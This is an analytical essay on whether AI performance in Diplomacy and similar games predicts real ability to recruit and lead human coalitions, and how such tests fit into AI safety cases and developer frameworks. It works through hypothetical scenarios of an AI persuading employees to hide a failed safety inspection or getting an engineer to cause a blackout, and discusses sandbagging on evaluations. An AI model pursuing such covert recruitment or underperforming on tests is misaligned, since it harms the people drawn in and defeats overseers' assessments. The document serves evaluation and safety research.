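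An AI system trying to persuade a laboratory's seven employees to switch to a new chemical supplier would have to find out whose agreement it needs and what they care about, which may be price, convenience or a friend at the old supplier. In Diplomacy everyone wants supply centres, so France can guess what Italy will accept. Diplomacy players also all hand in their orders at the end of the turn, while an employee can put off a decision for months without ever refusing. France can count its centres every autumn, but the laboratory may not know for a year whether the new supplier is any better.

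A good game score is therefore not enough to show that a model can lead. But a model with a poor score might still lead well outside the game, because some of the tools that leaders use don't exist in Diplomacy.

### Which way each difference pushes

| | In Diplomacy | In the laboratory | Easier for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Everyone knows every legal order | The AI has to learn who can approve what | In the game |
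| Attention | Players need allies, so they read messages | Staff can ignore an email | In the game |
| Standing | All players start roughly equal | The AI is an outsider without authority | In the game |
| Money | None | An AI with a budget can pay for help | Outside |
| Contacts | Six at most | Thousands at once | Outside |
| Partners' interests | Every ally is also a rival | Everyone may gain from the plan | Outside |
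| Reputation | Anonymous players start each game afresh | A broken promise can follow the AI | In the game |
| Law | No promise binds and no lie is a crime | Contracts bind and fraud is a crime | Depends on the plan |
| Identity | Anonymous players can't check who is writing | Staff can ask for a meeting | In the game |
| Advice | Everyone at the table is a rival | Staff can ask a friend or a lawyer | In the game |

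The number of people an AI can contact may matter most. In Wongkamjan and colleagues' games, about 11% of CICERO's attempts to persuade people succeeded. That is a poor rate for a player with six possible partners, but an AI that needs one volunteer and can write to a thousand people would get about ten even at a rate of 1%. It could also pay the volunteer, as Bengt did when it needed a gym assembled.

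Persuasion is unusually hard in Diplomacy because the players are rivals. Italy, for example, has good reason to distrust France. A laboratory's staff have no such reason to distrust someone who offers them cheaper chemicals, so a model that often fails to convince Italy might still convince them.

Reputation and law hinder a dishonest organiser much more than an honest one. A contract can help an honest organiser, because a supplier that can sue over an unpaid bill has less need to trust it. An AI that wants staff to hide a failed safety inspection can't use a contract. Each employee also risks prosecution, and any of them might describe the request to a friend who has nothing to gain from the cover-up. In Diplomacy, Italy can consult Austria about France's offer, but Austria is also competing to win and may lie.

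Game results could therefore understate how well AI would manage a coalition in an open, lawful project with a budget, and overstate how well it would do in a secret one. Nobody has measured either error.

### Majorities and unanimity

The skill a plan requires also depends on how many people have to go along with it. Suppose the AI approaches the seven employees separately, and each complies with probability p whatever the others do. The chance that exactly k of them comply is

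P(k) = C(7, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁷⁻ᵏ

where C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from seven. A majority takes at least four, so its probability is P(4) + P(5) + P(6) + P(7). The probability that all seven comply is p⁷.

| Chance that each person complies | A majority complies | All seven comply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 71% | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 97% | 21% |
| 0.9 | 99.7% | 48% |
| 0.99 | over 99.9% | 93% |

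If each person complies with probability 0.6, the AI would win a vote on the new supplier 71% of the time, but it would get all seven people to hide the inspection only about 3% of the time. To raise that to 71%, each person would have to comply with probability 0.95. The employees would also have to keep quiet over time. If each has a 99% chance of doing so in a given month, the chance that all seven keep quiet for a year is 0.99⁸⁴, or 43%.

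Diplomacy rarely sets a task this demanding, since France needs only one partner to take Munich.

People in a real group influence one another, which changes these results. Suppose half of all such laboratories trust the AI, so each employee complies with probability 0.9, and the other half don't, so each complies with probability 0.3. The average is still 0.6, but the chance that all seven comply rises from 2.8% to 24%, while the chance that a majority complies falls from 71% to 56%. In the extreme case, where everyone copies one respected colleague, both chances are 60%. An AI that needs unanimity would then do better to win over that colleague than to persuade seven people one at a time.

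The dependence of employees' decisions on one another can also work against the AI. If two employees dislike each other so much that neither will join a plan the other supports, unanimity is impossible. An employee who refuses may also warn the others.

An AI that can choose its recruits can also get around the problem by asking more people. If it needs any seven people and each agrees with probability 0.6, it has to ask about 12 on average. Refusals only delay a lawful project, but if the project is secret, each person who refuses still knows about it. If one refuser in ten reports the plan, the AI has a 64% chance of finding seven recruits before the first report. If half of them do, the chance is 13%. Being able to contact many people at once therefore helps much less when a plan depends on secrecy.

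### People who led both kinds of team

*Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* is the closest study to a direct test of transfer, though all its leaders were people. Weidmann, Xu and Deming had 249 people each lead six teams of three human followers and six teams of three AI followers running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The teams solved puzzles such as identifying a strange fish and the virus that had infected it. Each member had some clues that nobody else could see, and followers could talk only to the leader. The leader then had to estimate how likely each of five answers was.

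The researchers report a correlation of 0.81 between leaders' scores with human and AI teams (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.88), after correcting for measurement error. Six teams give only a rough measure of a leader's ability, and the noise pulls the observed correlation towards zero. The uncorrected correlation was 0.67, which is the better guide to how well one set of test scores would predict the other.

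Leaders could also have done well in both settings because they typed fast or were good at puzzles. The researchers measured these skills and fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) beforehand and adjusted for them. After this adjustment, the correlation was 0.69 with the correction for measurement error and 0.52 without it. AI followers therefore seem like good substitutes for human ones in this task when the leader is human. However, they were less sensitive to emotion. Leaders who used more positive language did better with human teams, but the link was weaker and less certain with AI teams.

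The result may not hold for AI leaders. A person who leads both kinds of team well probably relies on the same intelligence and social sense for both, but a language model's abilities may not go together as a person's do. People who are good at mental arithmetic tend to be good at other mathematics, while a pocket calculator can only do the arithmetic. A model might lead copies of itself well because they share its expectations, but lose human followers by misreading their mood. Human followers might also resent taking instructions from a machine. Godazgar and colleagues' bargaining game suggests this, since players labelled "AI" earned less.

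The puzzles also left out most of coalition management. The followers had no rival interests and took no risks, so leaders needed to ask good questions more than they needed to persuade. The better leaders asked more questions and had more back-and-forth with their teams, but writing more words made no clear difference. By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI persuaders outperformed human experts largely because they wrote so much. A model that excels at changing opinions might therefore be a mediocre leader of a team like these.

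### Games as training and as tests for people

Practising a game seems to do little for people's other abilities. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) combined earlier studies of chess lessons, music lessons and memory training. The average benefits for thinking skills and schoolwork were small to moderate, and were smaller in better-designed studies, such as those where the comparison group also did something new. Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on several cognitive tests, but *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* points out that more able people may be more likely to take up chess and do well at it.

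A game can still be a useful test even if practising it teaches nothing else. Simons, Wohlgenannt and colleagues (2020), in *Good gamers, good managers?*, compared business students' scores in the strategy game Civilization with their results in exercises that employers use to assess managers. High scorers were better at solving problems and at organising and planning. The exercises also covered communication and influencing others, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *New research says video games useful in assessing capabilities of aspiring managers*. These skills are closer to coalition management, but the researchers' main finding doesn't include them. The study had only 40 students, so it could easily have missed a moderate link between these skills and game scores.

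The same distinction applies to AI. A model's Diplomacy score may be a fair sign of wider ability if the model has never trained on the game. If a developer trains it to win, its score can rise without any change in how it would deal with a laboratory's staff, just as a chess lesson can improve a child's chess and nothing else.

### Models trained on games and tested elsewhere

Alex Duffy's company, Good Start Labs, trained Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, on Diplomacy. In *We Trained an AI on a Board Game*, Duffy (2026) reports that the model improved by more than 10% on other games, including the cooperative card game Hanabi. It also did better on Tau2, a test of customer support, and on a test of industrial maintenance. Duffy attributes these gains to Diplomacy teaching a model to keep track of context and shifting priorities.

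This is a real sign of transfer, although it comes from a company that makes game environments for training AI. But a customer who wants to change a flight already wants the agent to succeed, so the agent doesn't have to win him over. Other kinds of training also raise the same score. Surge AI, which sells training data, reports a gain of 5.3 percentage points on Tau2 after training a model on office tasks, so the improvement from game training may have nothing to do with alliances.

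Good Start Labs' *Diplomacy RL* describes training a similar model, possibly the same one, to play France against six copies of xAI's Grok 4 Fast. The model earned points for gaining and holding centres, plus 0.02 for each message it sent before moving, whatever the message said. France's average rose from 3.9 to 4.9 centres before the run stopped, after 25 of 240 planned updates. The reward did not depend directly on whether France kept its promises or whether anyone would ally with it again.

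Training on much simpler games also improves models' reasoning. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a small model play tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a simplified Hanabi with copies of itself. Its results improved by up to 28.7% in harder games it hadn't practised. When teams of the trained models worked on mathematics and general questions, scores rose by 3.5% on average. In a system where models debate their answers, a version trained only on tic-tac-toe was among the best, averaging 75.0 against 72.5 for the untrained model. Tic-tac-toe involves no allies or persuasion, so the model probably learned careful reasoning that carried over to the debates.

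*Stratagem* (2026) reports gains from a newer method of the same kind, again in mathematics, code and general reasoning. But *Playpen* (2025) found that models lost other skills when trained to imitate good examples of dialogue games, though not when they learned by playing. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of how AI agents learn from their own experience, warns that self-play "can create brittle competence".

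Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, came closer to social skill by training small models on games such as Werewolf and Avalon, in which some players have secret loyalties. Rewarding a model only for winning was unreliable. In Werewolf, the win rate peaked at 88% but ended at 38%. Rewarding particular skills worked better, and it improved models' reading of other players more consistently than their influence over them. One model's accuracy at identifying each player's side in Avalon rose from 55% to 78%.

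After further training, a model that played all the good players in Werewolf won between 72% and 96% of its games against nine different models, so its skill carried over to new opponents. But its teammates were all copies of itself, so the study doesn't show whether it could lead anyone else.

One skill learned in Avalon would not transfer to human groups. In this game, the Assassin can win at the end by identifying one particular opponent. A model trained in this role won more often by taking less part in the group. It learned to say very little beyond brief agreement and save its effort for the final guess.

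Zhang and colleagues also report that raters found the trained models more persuasive, but the raters only read transcripts, and a language model seems to have supplied some of the ratings. The paper contains a placeholder for an unfinished result, so its figures may change.

### From model partners to human ones

Skill in games with model partners can carry over to a workplace only if it also works with people. In *τ*-bench, the predecessor of Tau2, a language model normally plays the customer, so putting people in that role allows a direct comparison. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in the same 165 tasks and compared them with 31 models.

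The models playing customers were too easy to deal with. They tended to give all the necessary information at once, and when the agent made a mistake, they tried something else where a person might have complained. As a result, agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real ones. The best model scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of how closely a simulated customer resembles a person, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. If models are as accommodating in games, a tournament among them will exaggerate how well the winner would manage human allies.

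*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers made the agent look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. A fixed reduction in simulated scores therefore wouldn't correct the error. *Beyond Survival* (2025) makes a related criticism of research on Werewolf, most of which relies on models playing one another and produces formulaic talk.

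*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) also offers encouraging evidence of transfer between AI and human partners. Its Avalon agent performed competitively against much larger models and then won 67% of its games against people. Participants rated it more highly than their human teammates. The agent used a separate statistical model to work out who was on which side, much as CICERO used a planner, so the result is little evidence of how a language model would perform alone. But at least one system has done well with both kinds of partner in the same game, although Avalon lasts for one sitting and assigns each player a side.

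### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have scored the same AI models in games and as leaders of human teams. Researchers could adapt Weidmann, Xu and Deming's method fairly easily. They would have a dozen models each play full-press Diplomacy and a voting game such as Agent Island, then randomly assign each model to lead many human teams. Human leaders would run other teams under the same conditions. Cost may be one reason nobody has done this, since Weidmann, Xu and Deming spent $114 per participant on the human version of their test and $23 on the AI version.

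The main result would be a rank correlation, which measures how similar the models' order is in the two settings:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's rank in games and its rank as a leader. Suppose the top two of five models swap places between the settings, as do the bottom two. Each of these four has d = 1, so the sum of d² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Even with 12 models, a ρ of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.4 to 0.95, so the researchers would want to test as many models as they could.

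A high correlation could simply mean that stronger models are better at everything. The researchers should therefore record each model's general ability and its score in no-press games, and check whether full-press results predict leadership any better than those do. They would also need to report how the models compared with the human leaders, because the best of 12 models might still be a poor leader.

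The choice of team task matters just as much. Puzzles would test whether a model can gather information and coordinate, but there should also be a task in which members could lose their own money if others dropped out. Some teams would know from the start that their leader was an AI, and the rest would learn it afterwards. Comparing two versions of one model, only one of them trained on Diplomacy, would also help. If the training raised the model's game score but its human teams did no better, researchers would know not to use game-trained models' scores to predict how well they lead.

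## What game results can support in a safety case

Nobody has measured how well a game score predicts an AI system's ability to lead people, but developers still have to decide whether a model is safe to release. They can treat a strong game result as a warning that the model may have this ability. A weak result is harder to use, because a model can do badly at Diplomacy if it is poorly prompted or unwilling to lie. This is a problem for inability arguments, which depend on weak results.

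### The premises of an inability argument

Clymer and colleagues set out the premises that an inability argument needs. A developer might use such an argument to show that its model couldn't black out a city, even if it tried and nothing restrained it.

| Premise | In the example | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The testers know the routes to the harm | The model could break into the grid's control system | They missed a route |
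| A safe test stands in for a necessary step on each route | The model has to find security flaws in practice software | The real step is easier, or the model can avoid it |
| The model fails the test | It finds almost none of the flaws | The testers made errors |
| The test drew out its best effort | It still fails after training on examples of success | The examples didn't suit the model |
| The model will stay unable while it is in use | The developer keeps checking after release | New tools or further training add the ability |

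A route is closed if there is one necessary step that the model can't perform, but the developer has to close every route. If the developer is 95% sure that each of three routes is closed, and the three judgements are independent, it can be only 86% sure that all three are. Goemans and colleagues treat the claims in their template as either true or false, but they suggest attaching probabilities to them in future.

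Their template, written for cyberattacks, has similar stages. The developer describes each route by its attacker, method and target, picks tests for the abilities it requires, and shows that the tests were adequate. The developer has to cover at least the easiest attacks, since a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. The template also lists "defeaters", or reasons the evidence might not support a claim. Test quality matters a great deal because, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out, developers can't prove analytically what such opaque systems will do.

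### Getting people to do what the model can't

A model that fails every hacking test might still black out the city if it could get an engineer with access to the grid to do the work. The testers would have to add this route themselves, because Goemans and colleagues' template is for assessing whether a model could raise an untrained attacker to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. That attacker already has a plan and gets the skill from the model, but these roles are reversed when a model recruits an engineer. Goemans and colleagues leave threats from AI systems acting on their own to later research.

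Only some versions of this route require the model to manage a coalition. If the plan needs a dozen operators to cooperate knowingly for a month, the model has to recruit them and hold the group together. But when one engineer changing one setting is enough, the model could present the request as routine or pay for it, as Bengt paid to have a gym assembled. In those cases, a failed Diplomacy test would give little assurance of safety. The developer could limit the model's access to money, but the argument would then depend on a safeguard as well as the model's inability.

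Where the route does need a coalition, the developer has to choose a game to stand in for it. Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators may have an incentive to choose tasks the system does badly. Such tasks would be easy to find among games, since GPT-OSS won most of its short So Long Sucker matches but few of the long ones. An outside body could choose the game, or the developer could commit to one before seeing any results.

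The developer also needs a pass mark, which should be based on human performance. For cyberattacks, Goemans and colleagues recommend measuring how attackers at different skill levels perform without AI. The equivalent here would be to measure what capable human organisers score in the same game against the same opponents. Most tournaments among language models have no human players, so their rankings don't provide a pass mark.

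### Whether leading a group needs its own test

Leading a group involves persuading people and planning what they will do, and developers can already test for both. This is a good argument against adding another test, because developers can make an inability argument by showing that a model fails at just one necessary step. If a model can't persuade anybody, it can't recruit anybody, so developers don't need to test whether it could keep recruits together. Clymer and colleagues reason similarly about dangerous strategies that testers have overlooked. They suggest testing how well a model plans, since a poor planner is unlikely to come up with such strategies itself. A full game is also expensive, and its score mixes social skill with tactics.

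The argument for a separate test is that persuasion and planning tests don't measure the skill of holding a group together over time. A persuasion test usually ends after one conversation, and a planning test may not include anyone who gets bored, quarrels with a colleague or has second thoughts. In the petition study, how much a conversation changed people's opinions was a poor predictor of how many would sign. Luna hired a team and wrote an attendance policy but later forgot it.

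Luna's case suggests that separate tests can make a model look like a better leader than it is. In a safety case, that error only makes the assessment more cautious. Underestimating the model is the dangerous error. Goemans and colleagues note among their defeaters that abilities can interact, so scores on separate tasks may miss what a system can do when it combines them. For example, a model that is only moderately persuasive might hold a group together because it remembers each member's worries and asks for help at the right moment.

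Which side is right depends on how the model does on the existing tests. If it clearly fails at persuasion, a separate test of whether it can lead people adds little. But AI models have already persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters, so a developer of a leading model probably can't claim that its model fails at persuasion. The developer can then either assume that the model could lead people or test that ability directly.

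Assuming that a model can lead a group takes less work than testing for it separately, and there is a precedent for this approach. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union, describes treating models as having crossed a danger threshold because OpenAI couldn't rule it out. The developer would then have to argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model will reliably behave well. *Safety cases for frontier AI* predicts that most safety cases will eventually shift to such arguments as models cross more thresholds. A separate test is worth running mainly if the developer wants to claim that its model is persuasive but can't lead a group.

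Such a test should have easier and harder versions. Clymer and colleagues recommend this to show a margin of safety, meaning that the model falls well short of the dangerous ability. In Diplomacy, the easiest version might be to get one support order from a neighbour, a harder one to keep an ally for three game years, and the hardest to unite several powers against the leader. A model that fails the easiest version after serious training has a wide margin. If Every's account of o3's coalition against Germany is right, a leading model had already managed something like the hardest version in 2025.

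### How much a pass or a failure should change

As an invented example, suppose 200 models take a game test, and half of them can lead a group of people. Of the 100 able models, 90 pass, but so do 40 of the others, perhaps because they move their armies well or face weak opponents.

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 models able to lead people | 90 | 10 |
| 100 models unable to | 40 | 60 |

Before the test, the probability that any one model is able is 50%. Among the 130 that pass, 90 are able, so a pass raises the probability to 69%. Among the 70 that fail, 10 are able, so a failure lowers it to 14%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer for a failure:

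P(able | fail) = P(fail | able) × P(able) / [P(fail | able) × P(able) + P(fail | unable) × P(unable)]

= (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.14

Here P(able | fail) is the probability that a model is able, given that it failed, and the other terms follow the same pattern.

Now suppose 40 of the 100 able models fail, some because they decline to deceive and others because the testers prompted them badly. The failures then include 40 able models and 60 unable ones, so a failure lowers the probability that a model is able only to 40%. Such a high failure rate among able models is quite possible, since Devstral-Small won far more games after Duffy and colleagues rewrote its instructions.

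Playing more games under the same conditions wouldn't help much. It would reduce the effect of luck, but a model that refuses to lie in the first game will probably refuse in the next 20, and a bad prompt would affect every game.

The updated probability also depends on what the developer believed beforehand. If other evidence, such as a persuasion test, had already put the probability at 80%, a failure on the better test would lower it to 40%, while a failure on the worse test would lower it only to 73%.

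A failure lowers the probability that a model is able from 50% to 5% only if no more than about three of the 100 able models fail, assuming that 60 of the 100 unable ones still do. Making the game harder for unable models helps much less, because even if all 100 of them failed, no more than five able models could fail. A developer that wants to use a game in an inability argument should therefore put most of its effort into elicitation, so that able models show what they can do.

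### Drawing out the best effort

Clymer and colleagues regard supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of people doing the task well, as the best check for hidden ability. Failure after this training is strong evidence that the model can't do the task, at least in the way the examples show. Failure after trial-and-error training is weaker evidence, because the model may never have hit on a good strategy. Diplomacy is unusually well suited to fine-tuning because of the large archive of human games that CICERO's team used.

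Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, OpenAI tests models at their highest settings, with the best available supporting software, and uses a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons. It still treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model could do. A game test would need the same measures, especially since a refusal to betray an ally could otherwise look like poor play.

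However, fine-tuning would also help more unable models pass if it improved their play but not their dealings with people. Suppose that after training, 97 of the 100 able models pass, but so do 60 of the 100 unable ones. A failure now lowers the probability that a model is able from 50% to 7%, while a pass raises it only to 62%. This suits an inability argument, which relies on failures. A developer looking for early signs of danger should also record the score before training, when a pass is better evidence of wider ability.

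### Loyal players and honest winners

The Claude models' preference for peace in Every's tournament doesn't show that they were unable to betray an ally or hold a coalition together. A different prompt might remove the preference, and so might further training by someone who obtained a copy of the model.

Loyal play fits better into what Clymer and colleagues call a trustworthiness argument, which claims that a model behaves well even though it could cause harm. This needs much more evidence than a few games, because the model has to behave consistently in a wide variety of situations, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and keep doing so after release. A few games are also unlikely to reveal rare failures. A model that betrays its partners in one game out of 1,000 has a 98% chance of betraying no one in 20 games, but would betray them in about 1,000 games out of a million.

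A model might also underperform on purpose during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that models then were very unlikely to be capable of it, and they recommended fine-tuning as a check. In a game, sandbagging could look exactly like loyalty, since both might lead a player to pass up an undefended centre.

Coalition management doesn't require lying, so a player's honesty is not evidence that it lacks the skill. A player that, as France, picks allies with matching interests, keeps its promises and wins has shown at least as much skill as one that wins by treachery. If GPT-6 Astra does win at Diplomacy while lying little, as an unverified chart suggests, that is evidence of ability. An AI with this ability could still do harm without lying, because people who already share a harmful goal may follow a leader who tells them the truth.

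A developer should therefore report skill and honesty separately. Google DeepMind (2026) does something similar in its research on manipulation, measuring both how effectively a model manipulates people and how inclined it is to do so. The researchers randomly assigned people to a comparison group without AI or to one of two groups with it, which differed in how explicitly the model had been steered, and measured changes in attitudes and behaviour. A Diplomacy test could have a model play one set of games with instructions only to win and another with instructions to use any tactic the rules allow. The better result would estimate its ability, and the difference in conduct between the two sets would give some idea of its inclinations.

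### What developers' frameworks cover

Leading AI companies publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. These frameworks cover persuasion and manipulation unevenly.

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. The most dangerous level was a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. That would have included persuading people to make real sacrifices, which researchers have hardly tested. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. It now tracks an ability only if the ability is measurable, makes possible something that existing tools can't do, and could plausibly lead to severe harm that is immediate or irreversible. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries,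 or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit these criteria and that many of its risks needed solutions from society as a whole. It said it would deal with persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion, but argued that this doesn't let OpenAI "off the hook".

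OpenAI's reasoning is more convincing for persuasion as a harm in itself than as a step towards another harm. Coalition management would probably fail the same criteria, since people can organise groups without AI and groups take time to build. But it could still supply the missing step in a biological or cyber attack, and OpenAI tracks both risks. The 2025 framework partly addresses this with "Long-range Autonomy", one of the research categories for abilities that OpenAI studies but doesn't yet track. It covers models that could carry out a severe attack without human direction, including by manipulating people where necessary.

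The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation as a risk, mainly through influence operations and election interference. But it sets no capability levels for this risk, and OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. The company believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That is reasonable for mass campaigns, but a model that quietly recruited seven employees would probably be harder to detect than one running thousands of fake accounts. Monitoring is also a safeguard, so it can't support a claim that the model is unable to manipulate people.

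These policies may change. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI announced in September that GPT-6 Astra had reached the framework's highest level for cyberattacks, its *Path to Astra* still linked to the version that omits persuasion.

Google moved in the other direction in September 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that the company had developed new tests with human participants. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes a model at this threshold as able to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably be expected to cause severe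 harm. The threshold is still exploratory.

This is closer to coalition management than OpenAI's current approach, because it includes behaviour and allows for repeated interactions. But Google classes manipulation as misuse, which concerns what a person might do with the model. A model that gathered willing sympathisers on its own initiative might not meet the definition. The omission matters because Google considers a model acceptable to release if it reaches none of its thresholds, on the grounds that it shouldn't have the abilities needed for severe harm. In practice, this is an inability argument that covers only the abilities on Google's list.

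Anthropic says its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, covers harmful manipulation and sorts models into tiers of ability. Its separate, voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for regular risk reports and outside review of them.

OpenAI's and Google's frameworks don't appear to call for games among several parties, and Anthropic's summary of its compliance framework doesn't mention any. A developer might still use one, since companies usually report individual tests in the system cards they publish with new models. It could add the game to its biological or cyber assessment, without creating a new risk category, to test whether a model that fails at the technical work could get a group of people to do it.
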